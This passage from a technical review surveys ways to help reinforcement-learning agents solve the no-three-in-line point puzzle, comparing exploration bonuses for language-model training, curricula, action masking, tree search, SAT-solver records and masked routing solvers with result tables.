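Here N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x. The model can write the reasoning in countless ways, but it gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, so the counts are informative. The point puzzle has no short final answer to count, since the answer is the grid itself.

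A second version subtracts a constant such as 0.5 from the bonus, so that answers the model has given more than four times receive a negative signal. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. Seven repeat an answer the model has given 100 times, and the eighth is new. GRPO alone would provide no learning signal for this group. With the bonus weight of 0.2 that the researchers used for one model, the repeated answers get −0.08 each and the new one gets +0.10. The researchers apply the update only to the reasoning, not to the answer itself, to stop the model from collecting bonuses by writing arbitrary answers.

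A third version ignores history and penalises answers repeated within the same group. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on 7,500 easier problems or 3,840 harder ones, with three random seeds. The table shows average results on four mathematics benchmarks at the end of training. The first number is the success rate with one attempt, and the second is the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

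| Training | Llama, easier | Llama, harder | Qwen, easier | Qwen, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5%, 39.5% | 19.6%, 36.2% | 38.1%, 59.3% | 39.9%, 58.0% |
| Count bonus | 23.3%, 42.5% | 20.8%, 38.8% | 37.2%, 58.2% | 39.2%, 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus constant | 22.8%, 41.7% | 24.2%, 39.3% | 39.1%, 57.8% | 41.9%, 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats | 23.8%, 42.6% | 22.7%, 41.0% | 38.2%, 61.0% | 41.2%, 59.4% |

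The plain count bonus helped Llama but slightly reduced Qwen's single-attempt success rate. The other two versions were better than GRPO on nearly every measure, by up to about five percentage points. Some of this advantage comes from preventing a late decline. Llama trained with GRPO on the harder problems solved 47.4% of the test problems within 32 attempts at its best point, but only 36% at the end of training. With the count bonus minus a constant, its best result on that measure was lower, at 44.8%.

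Song and colleagues suspect that the plain bonus generalises poorly because it keeps rewarding wrong answers the model has already tried. But it consistently increased the number of training problems the models solved. That result matters more than the test scores when the goal is to solve a single puzzle, because the model only has to produce one perfect grid.

They also trained Llama on 996 problems that the base model had failed in all 512 attempts. It solved more of these with exploration than with GRPO alone, but training on them did not meaningfully improve its results on the test problems. A model may still solve a problem like these once in a few thousand attempts, far more often than an untrained agent completes an 11×11 grid.

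Other methods define novelty differently:

- *Count Counts* (2025) applies a coin-flipping network to the model's internal representation of its reasoning.
- *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) uses RND and adds the bonus after calculating the advantages, so that the bonus doesn't distort the comparison between right and wrong answers.
- *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to the advantage.
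- *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards answers whose internal representations differ from the others in the group.
- *CDE* (2025) rewards answers that the model itself considered improbable, but limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward. If a wrong answer earns 0, that limit is 0 as well, so the bonus can't help the model find its first right answer.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports a more consistent benefit. It tested a method that separates novelty from the main training objective, using Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-3B on seven mathematics benchmarks. The method outperformed DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, with every novelty bonus tested.

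### Less favourable results

Independent tests have been less encouraging. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained language-model agents that were rewarded only for completing a task, in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*. On programming problems, the RND bonus did worse than GRPO with no bonus. The starting model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, and the best of the existing methods reached a success rate of 64%. Training with that method made the model much more reliable, but the model apparently got no learning signal from the problems it had never solved before training.

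Szot and colleagues' own method reached 73%. The model writes a short plan and then acts on it. The method samples plans more randomly than actions, and it sometimes shows the model an earlier plan that failed and requires a different one. They argue that different plans are more likely than random actions to produce different results, because random actions often differ only superficially, as when an agent taps the same button in two slightly different places. On the grid, a plan might be a symmetry to follow or an order in which to fill the rows, though nobody has shown that such plans would help PPO there.

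*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a novelty bonus on an agent that searches for information. After training without the bonus, the agent could solve five new problems but could no longer solve one it had solved before. The net gain was smaller with the bonus, but a memory conflict stopped that run at step 700 of 1,000, so the comparison is weak evidence against the bonus. According to the study, the untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, which left little for a bonus to add.

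None of these studies involved placing points or shapes under hard geometric constraints, and Ramanathan and colleagues didn't test their suggestion. The case for using a bonus on the point puzzle therefore rests on results from very different tasks. Novelty was also meaningful in those tasks because they had similar states or repeated answers, an advantage the raw grid lacks.

### Starting with easier problems

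A curriculum raises the chance of a first success by giving the agent easier problems it can already solve. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of length ten, the model never gave a right answer, so the reward was zero throughout.

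Plain reinforcement learning failed, as expected, and so did three methods designed for sparse rewards. Two of these estimate the value of each reasoning step by completing the answer several times from that step, but if every completion fails, every step gets the same value. In one variant, the completions came from a stronger model that solved 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. The steps then received varied rewards, but the trained model still didn't learn and often repeated the same words. The third method encourages diverse answers by rewarding a group of answers if at least one is right. Its failure doesn't rule out novelty bonuses, because it doesn't use one.

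Changing the training problems worked, with no change to the reward. When half of the graphs had only five branches of length five, the model learned to solve the large ones too. A model trained only on these smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. But very easy graphs didn't help. With just two branches, the model learned to check two and stop, and with branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer directly. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so the researchers didn't need to know in advance which sizes would help.

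A perfect solution to the point puzzle can't be extended to a perfect solution on the next grid size, which limits the obvious curriculum of moving from small grids to large ones. A perfect 10×10 configuration already has two points in every row and column. After adding an eleventh row and column, the only new cell that doesn't put a third point in a full row or column is the corner where they meet. The result has at most 21 points, but a perfect 11×11 configuration needs 22. An agent that began the larger grid by repeating a memorised 10×10 solution therefore couldn't complete it perfectly. The curriculum could help only if the agent had learned something more general, and its network would have to accept grids of different sizes.

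A gentler curriculum would keep the grid the same size and raise the target number of points. On a 10×10 grid, 2.9% of Kudriashov's random searches reached 18 points, which is often enough for a binary reward to work. The target could then rise to 19 and 20. The last step would still be hard, because a good 19-point grid may have no room for a 20th point.

### Learning from examples first

Supervised pretraining raises the starting success probability by having the policy imitate good solutions. In text-generation experiments by Razin and colleagues, even a small amount of pretraining helped on inputs where reinforcement learning alone had made little progress. For the point puzzle, the policy could train on good but imperfect grids without being shown the answer, which known perfect grids of the same size would reveal.

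PatternBoost provides some evidence that this can work. According to Ramanathan and colleagues, its transformer matched the optimum on grids up to 14×14 without any optimal grids in its initial training data. The greedy search that completed its proposals contributed to this result, so it is unclear how well imitation alone would perform.

### Rare rewards in mathematical search

The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open problem in algebra, leads to a search problem with the same kind of all-or-nothing reward. The agent starts with a pair of words in the symbols x and y and their inverses, and tries to reduce the pair to just x and y. It can invert a word, multiply it by the other, or put a third word in front of it and that word's inverse behind it. The conjecture says that this reduction is always possible for pairs that describe the trivial group. The agent gets no sign of progress until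 it reaches the goal, and the pair may have to become longer before it can become shorter.

*What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) trained PPO on this task. The agent beat breadth-first search and solved some cases that were hard for greedy search, which tries the shortest pairs first. But it didn't outperform greedy search overall.

Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difficulty in *The Two-Hump Problem*. They tested an improved greedy search on 1,190 cases from a standard benchmark. It solved 604 by examining at most 10,000 pairs per case. Raising the limit to 1 million solved only 36 more, and raising it to 10 million solved no others. Most cases were thus either easy or out of reach, leaving few of intermediate difficulty for a curriculum. Creating practice problems by scrambling a solved pair didn't help, because greedy search easily undid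 the scrambling.

One solution was to create harder practice problems and change the moves. Applying algebraic transformations to solvable pairs keeps them solvable but often makes the solution much less obvious. Many elementary moves were also combined into one larger move. With these larger moves, greedy search examined at most 614 pairs to solve every case that had previously taken up to a million.

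Fagan and colleagues solved more than 100 previously open benchmark cases. The larger moves seem to explain most of this progress, because greedy search with those moves left 550 cases unsolved, the same number that remained open at the end. Their PPO agent found shorter solutions than search did, especially in hard cases, but apparently solved no additional cases on this benchmark.

Small solutions can be more useful as starting points in other problems. *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search* (2023) looks for graphs with as many edges as possible but no cycles of length three or four, and starts its search for larger graphs from good smaller ones. Its best graph with 50 nodes has 175 edges, and its best with 51 nodes has 176. Attaching a new node to the 50-node graph by a single edge creates no cycle, so this is enough to match the 51-node record. The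 record for 56 nodes is four edges higher than for 55, so a single extra edge isn't enough. But each additional edge still improves the score, whereas an all-or-nothing reward for a perfect grid gives 21 valid points the same reward as none.

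## Ruling out illegal moves and planning ahead

An action mask restricts which moves the agent can make, whereas penalties, shaping, partial credit and exploration bonuses change its rewards. Ramanathan and colleagues' mask blocked only occupied cells. Also blocking every cell that would complete a line would make violations impossible, but the agent could still run out of legal cells before placing 2n points.

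### How a mask changes the gradient

A program usually applies a mask by replacing the scores of illegal actions with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. Huang and Ontañón illustrate the effect with four equally likely actions. Suppose the third is illegal, and the agent picks the first and earns +1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (illegal) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
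| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability, mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient, mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the policy-gradient formula still holds with masking, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is differentiable too, and the usual theorem applies to it.

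The proof requires the program to use the masked probabilities for both sampling and the gradient. A common mistake is to sample with the mask but compute the gradient without it. In the example, correct masking makes the updates cancel on average, as they should when every legal action earns the same reward. If the gradient omits the mask, the average update raises each legal score by 0.08 and lowers the illegal one by 0.25, because the agent never picks the illegal action and so never makes the update that would balance the others.

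### Masks against penalties

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in 2020, using PPO on a simple strategy game called μRTS. The agent earned +1 each time a worker harvested a resource or brought one back to base, and a return of 40 counted as solving the task. To give an order, the agent first had to select a square with one of its units on it. Usually only two squares qualified, so a random choice was valid one time in eight on a 4×4 map, but only one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

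They tried four penalties for invalid orders, from 0 to −1, and trained every agent for 500,000 steps with four random seeds. The table gives average returns at the end of training. The last column is for agents that trained with a mask and then played without it.

| Map | Best penalised agent | Masked agent | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40 | 17.3 |
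| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

Most penalised agents learned to avoid invalid orders, but on the larger maps they learned little else. With the largest penalty, they got no reward even on the smallest map, which fits the earlier point that a large penalty can discourage an agent from acting. Masked agents found their first reward within the first 0.1% of training on every map, even though the mask covered only which unit to command and which to attack, and agents could still get other parts of an order wrong.

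Agents became less reliable without the mask because training had done little to teach them to avoid the moves it blocked. On the 24×24 map, they selected an invalid square about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. This matters when a mask is available only during training, but a collinearity check takes so little compute that it can run on every move.

The agents trained with the mistaken gradient mostly reached 40 too, but their policies changed much more between updates. On the 24×24 map, they needed 49% of the training run to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

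A difference between 40 and 1 is too large to be luck, even with only four seeds. But mistakes are easier to recover from in the game than in the point puzzle. An invalid order wastes a turn, and the worker can harvest on the next. In the puzzle, a legal but badly chosen point stays on the grid for the rest of the episode.

### From violations to shortfalls

With a full mask, an episode ends when no legal cells remain. If that happens before 2n points are placed, the grid is valid but incomplete, and the shortfall is the number of points missing. Universität Bielefeld's *No-Three-in-Line Problem* calls the smallest possible shortfall on a grid its defect, so a grid that can legally hold 2n points has a defect of 0.

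A 4×4 grid shows how legal moves can cause a shortfall. A perfect configuration needs eight points.

```
three points     four points
. . . .          . . . .
. X X .          . X X .
. X . .          . X X .
. . . .          . . . .
```

Both grids are valid. On the left, seven cells are still legal, but the agent can no longer reach eight points. On the right, no legal cell remains, because the four points fill the two middle rows and the two middle columns, and the long diagonals through them rule out the corners. The mask would have allowed all of these placements.

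Counting shows that the third centre point was the mistake. Suppose a perfect 4×4 grid has c points in the four centre cells. The two middle rows need 4 − c more points at their ends, and so do the two middle columns. That makes 8 − c points, so the other c of the eight must be in the corners. The centre and corner cells together form the two long diagonals, which can hold at most four points. So 2c ≤ 4, which means a perfect grid has at most two centre points, and with three the best possible total is six.

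A mask could also check one move ahead and block any placement that would leave a row or column with too few legal cells to reach two points. This test would block the fourth centre point but not the third, because after three points every row and column still has enough legal cells. Detecting the dead end at that stage requires a deeper search or an argument like the one above.

Removing one point from each forbidden triple turns a full grid with v violations into a valid grid that is at most v points short. With masking, the PPO agent would not have had to learn which cells are legal, but it might still have got stuck at 21 points on the 11×11 grid.

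Masking doesn't make a sparse reward dense, either. The agent still needs a graded reward, such as +1 per point, to tell a grid with 21 points from one with 10. With a mask, that reward measures progress better because the total depends on how many points the agent places before it runs out of legal moves. In the original study, the agent placed all 2n points in every episode.

### Tree search among legal moves

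Zhang and colleagues combined a full mask with planning. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out many continuations of the current grid before it commits to a move. It completes each continuation with random legal placements and scores the result. To decide which move to try next, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{total}}}{N}},$$

where Q is the total score the move has earned so far, N is how often the search has tried it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries from the current grid. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few tries. The weight C shrinks as the search goes on. After a fixed number of tries, the program places the point it has tried most often and repeats the process from the new grid. It also saves the best grid from any of the random completions, even if it never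 follows that path.

A finished grid with m points scores $e^{2(m-n)/n}$. On a 70×70 grid, 140 points score 7.39 and 139 points score 7.18, so the score rises smoothly with the number of points, with no bonus for a perfect configuration.

In Zhang and colleagues' baseline, the search may choose any empty cell, and an illegal choice ends the attempt. The "validity cliff" that they blame for the PPO agent's failure describes this baseline better than it describes the agent.

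Placing a point never makes a blocked cell legal again, so after each placement the program only needs to draw the lines from the new point to the earlier ones and cross off the cells on them. There are fewer than 2n such lines with at most n cells each, so the work grows like n². Rechecking every empty cell against all the points would take on the order of n³ steps. A PPO agent could use the same update for its mask.

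The search also places points in symmetric groups. When it picks a cell, it tries to fill that cell and the three cells that quarter-turns of the grid would move it to. If the four points would break the rule, it fills only the cell it picked.

Zhang and colleagues added these features one at a time and ran each version with 20 random seeds. The table gives the average number of points and the average running time on the largest grid.

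| Version | 30×30 | 40×40 | 50×50 | 70×70 | Time at 70×70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any empty cell | 45.0 | 47.8 | 45.0 | 64.8 | 17 minutes |
| Legal cells only | 53.2 | 70.3 | 86.7 | 119.2 | 15.2 hours |
| + faster updates | 53.5 | 70.0 | 86.2 | 119.2 | 9.2 hours |
| + skipping mirror-image moves | 53.5 | 70.0 | 86.3 | 119.2 | 9.2 hours |
| + symmetric groups | 56.1 | 72.0 | 90.2 | 124.8 | 2.1 hours |
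| + saving the best grid | 55.4 | 72.6 | 89.8 | 124.6 | 2.2 hours |
| + reusing earlier search | 54.9 | 72.6 | 89.8 | 124.3 | 1.9 hours |
| Perfect configuration | 60 | 80 | 100 | 140 | |

The mask made by far the largest difference, nearly doubling the number of points at 50×50 and 70×70. However, each version had the same number of tries per move, not the same amount of time. The unmasked search finished in 17 minutes because its attempts ended early, so in 15 hours it could have made about fifty times as many tries. It might then have done somewhat better, though its results hardly improved between 30×30 and 50×50 despite the extra room.

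Skipping moves that are mirror images or rotations of each other made no measurable difference on its own, because a grid filled one point at a time soon loses its symmetry. Placing points in symmetric groups added about five points on a 70×70 grid and cut the running time by three-quarters.

In longer runs, the method found about 1.8n points on n×n grids with n from 82 to 119. Previously available constructions for these sizes had only about 1.5n points. Each run used a single processor core for up to two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report the best grid from all the runs at each size. The 119×119 grid has 216 points, 22 short of a perfect configuration.

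These results don't show how PPO would do with the same mask, because the search uses no neural network and learns nothing that carries over from one run to the next. The search also maximizes the number of points, and it still fell about 15 points short at 70×70, where perfect configurations exist. The results do show that a mask makes large grids manageable for a method that can look ahead. Zhang and colleagues suggest guiding the search with a learned policy in future work.

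### When symmetry rules out a perfect grid

Requiring symmetry reduces the number of choices, but it can also exclude every perfect configuration. On an 11×11 grid, if a configuration looks the same after a quarter-turn, its points come in groups of four, apart from a possible point in the centre. The centre can't hold a point, because any other point and its half-turn image lie on a line through it. The total must therefore be a multiple of four, so an agent that could place points only in these groups would end with at most 20, two short of the 22 in a perfect configuration.

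Zhang and colleagues' search avoids this problem by falling back on single points. Prellberg avoids it on grids with odd n by relaxing the symmetry on the diagonals, leaving one empty and putting a single pair of points on the other.

Among the symmetries Zhang and colleagues tested, quarter-turns gave the best results overall, and reflections across the middle of the grid did poorly. One explanation, from Universität Bielefeld, is that with such a reflection, two chosen points and their mirror images typically block on the order of n cells, while with a rotation the number grows only like log n. Universität Bielefeld's *table min defect* lists the smallest possible shortfall for each grid size and type of symmetry, so a symmetry can produce a perfect configuration only where the entry is 0.

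### Solvers that can undo a move

Unlike the PPO agent, a constraint solver can take back a point, so a dead end slows it down but doesn't ruin the attempt. Prellberg used CP-SAT, a general-purpose solver that fills in some cells, works out what follows, and backs up when it meets a contradiction. It also records new rules as it goes, so it doesn't repeat the same mistake elsewhere.

His perfect configurations for every size up to 60×60 depended heavily on symmetry. The full 60×60 problem has 3,600 yes-or-no variables and 546,354 constraints. Requiring quarter-turn symmetry reduces these to 900 variables and 136,660 constraints. In about an hour, the solver could handle grids up to about 20×20 without symmetry and 50×50 with it.

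Prellberg also ran 384 copies of the solver with different random seeds and stopped when the first one succeeded. He estimated that a single copy would take about 40 hours on average to solve a 44×44 grid, but the first of 384 would finish in about seven minutes. An agent that produces the same grid in every episode doesn't get this benefit from repeated attempts.

Most of his attempts to help the solver failed. Changing its settings made no clear difference. Starting a grid of size n + 2 from a solution of size n often stalled the search, which is further evidence against a curriculum that simply extends solutions from smaller grids.

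When Prellberg published these results in February 2026, the solver had found nothing for 61×61 or 62×62 within 10 million seconds. Both fell the same month. Universität Bielefeld records how quickly the limit then rose:

- Prellberg reached 64×64 in February, with code for graphics processors by Mitchell Riley, and 68×68 in March.
- In June, Marijn Heule of Carnegie Mellon University solved 70×70 and 72×72 with a new SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. He also filled the gaps at 65, 67 and 69.
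- Prellberg solved 74×74 in July. Heule solved 76×76, 71×71 and 73×73 in August.
- Prellberg set the current record, 156 points on a 78×78 grid, on 28 October.

Antipov (2026) reports in *16 пешек и 120 лет без ответа* that sizes 75 and 77 were still unsolved on 19 November. All the record grids have quarter-turn symmetry, with Prellberg's exception for odd sizes.

Finding every solution is much harder than finding one. *No‑Three‑In‑Line, Dumber* describes how Riley used 255 hours of graphics-processor time to count all 32,577 solutions for the 19×19 grid. His program repeatedly removes the cells on any line through two chosen points, as a full action mask would, but it also goes back and tries the alternatives.

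The solvers are far ahead of PPO, whose largest perfect grid was 10×10, but they worked on an easier version of the task. They could undo moves, and the record searches used symmetry to reduce the choices to about a quarter. The PPO agent had neither advantage, so the gap doesn't measure how much its reward limited its performance.

### When an exact mask is too hard to compute

The ideal mask would block every illegal move and every legal move that leads to a dead end. An agent with such a mask could choose at random from the remaining moves and still succeed. But computing the mask, like computing the ideal shaping potential, would require solving the rest of the point puzzle for every candidate placement.

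The same obstacle appears in research on delivery routes. In the travelling salesman problem with time windows, a vehicle must visit every customer once, each within a set period. It can arrive early and wait, but it can't arrive late. A simple mask blocks customers the vehicle has already visited or can no longer reach in time.

*Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-stop example to show that checking only whether the vehicle can reach the next stop in time isn't enough. The stops' time windows are 0–7, 1–4, 2–4 and 2–6, and visiting them in that order works. After the second stop, the vehicle could also reach the fourth in time, so the simple mask allows it. But going there first would make the vehicle too late for the third, whose window closes at 4. An exact mask would have to check every possible continuation. That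 problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of stops.

Bi and colleagues therefore used an approximate mask, combined with a penalty for late arrivals. The mask looks one step ahead and blocks a customer if going there would make any remaining customer impossible to reach in time. In a second version, an additional network learned to predict the mask, which made training up to 5.8 times faster.

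The table shows results for the hardest problems tested with 100 customers. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and a problem counts as unsolved if each of the eight routes broke at least one time window.

| Method | Unsolved | Time for 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 100% | 21 seconds |
| One step ahead | 16.3% | 48 seconds |
| Two steps ahead | 12.9% | 35 minutes |
| One step ahead, with mask prediction | 6.5% | 48 seconds |
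| Two steps ahead, with mask prediction | 5.6% | 35 minutes |

Looking a second step ahead took more than forty times as long and solved only a few more problems. The penalty alone was enough to solve every easy problem of the same size, so the value of the mask depends on how tight the constraints are.

The share of unsolved problems with the one-step mask rose from 2.7% with 50 customers to 16.3% with 100, but this increase may not be due to size alone. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) notes that the time windows in these hard problems get narrower as the number of customers grows, so the larger problems were also more tightly constrained.

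The models also seem to have become dependent on the mask, as the game-playing agents had. On medium problems with 50 customers, a model trained with only the penalty left 3.8% unsolved, while one trained with the one-step mask but tested without look-ahead left 47% unsolved.

In *LMask*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2025) let the model undo its choices instead of looking further ahead. The initial mask may allow too many moves, but it never blocks one that could still lead to a valid route. When the vehicle has no allowed customer left, the method goes back one stop, blocks the move it just undid and tries another. They prove that with unlimited backtracking, if a valid route exists, the method produces only valid routes and has a nonzero probability of producing each one.

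In practice, the method limits the number of steps back. Once the model reaches the limit, it may visit customers late, and during training it receives a penalty for doing so. Even with this limit, the method solved all 10,000 of the hard 100-customer problems in 18 seconds. In the same comparison, Bi and colleagues' two versions left 16.7% and 6.6% unsolved. The method's routes were on average only 0.2% longer than those of PyVRP, a conventional solver that took 4.3 hours.

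Backtracking alone doesn't explain this success. Li and colleagues also tested two simple rules with backtracking but no trained network, and both failed on every hard problem with 100 customers. Apparently, limited backtracking can fix the remaining dead ends only if a learned policy already avoids most of them.

The same approach would suit the point puzzle. A masked agent that got stuck at 21 points could remove the last one, block that cell and try again. On the 4×4 grid, it would first remove the fourth centre point, but would still run out of legal cells at six points or fewer until it also removed the third. On a larger grid, the fatal placement might be ten or more moves back, and the agent would have to try a huge number of continuations before undoing it. None of the routing studies tested their methods on such a puzzle.

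Even a mask that is easy to compute may not help. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* describes masking as "tractable but ineffective" for a delivery problem with vehicle capacities, return loads, route limits and time windows, but effective for one with only vehicle capacities. Bi and colleagues mention earlier work in which temporary violations helped a solver that improves an existing route step by step. An agent that could move points around a full grid might benefit in the same way, since the path from one violation to none may pass through grids with several.
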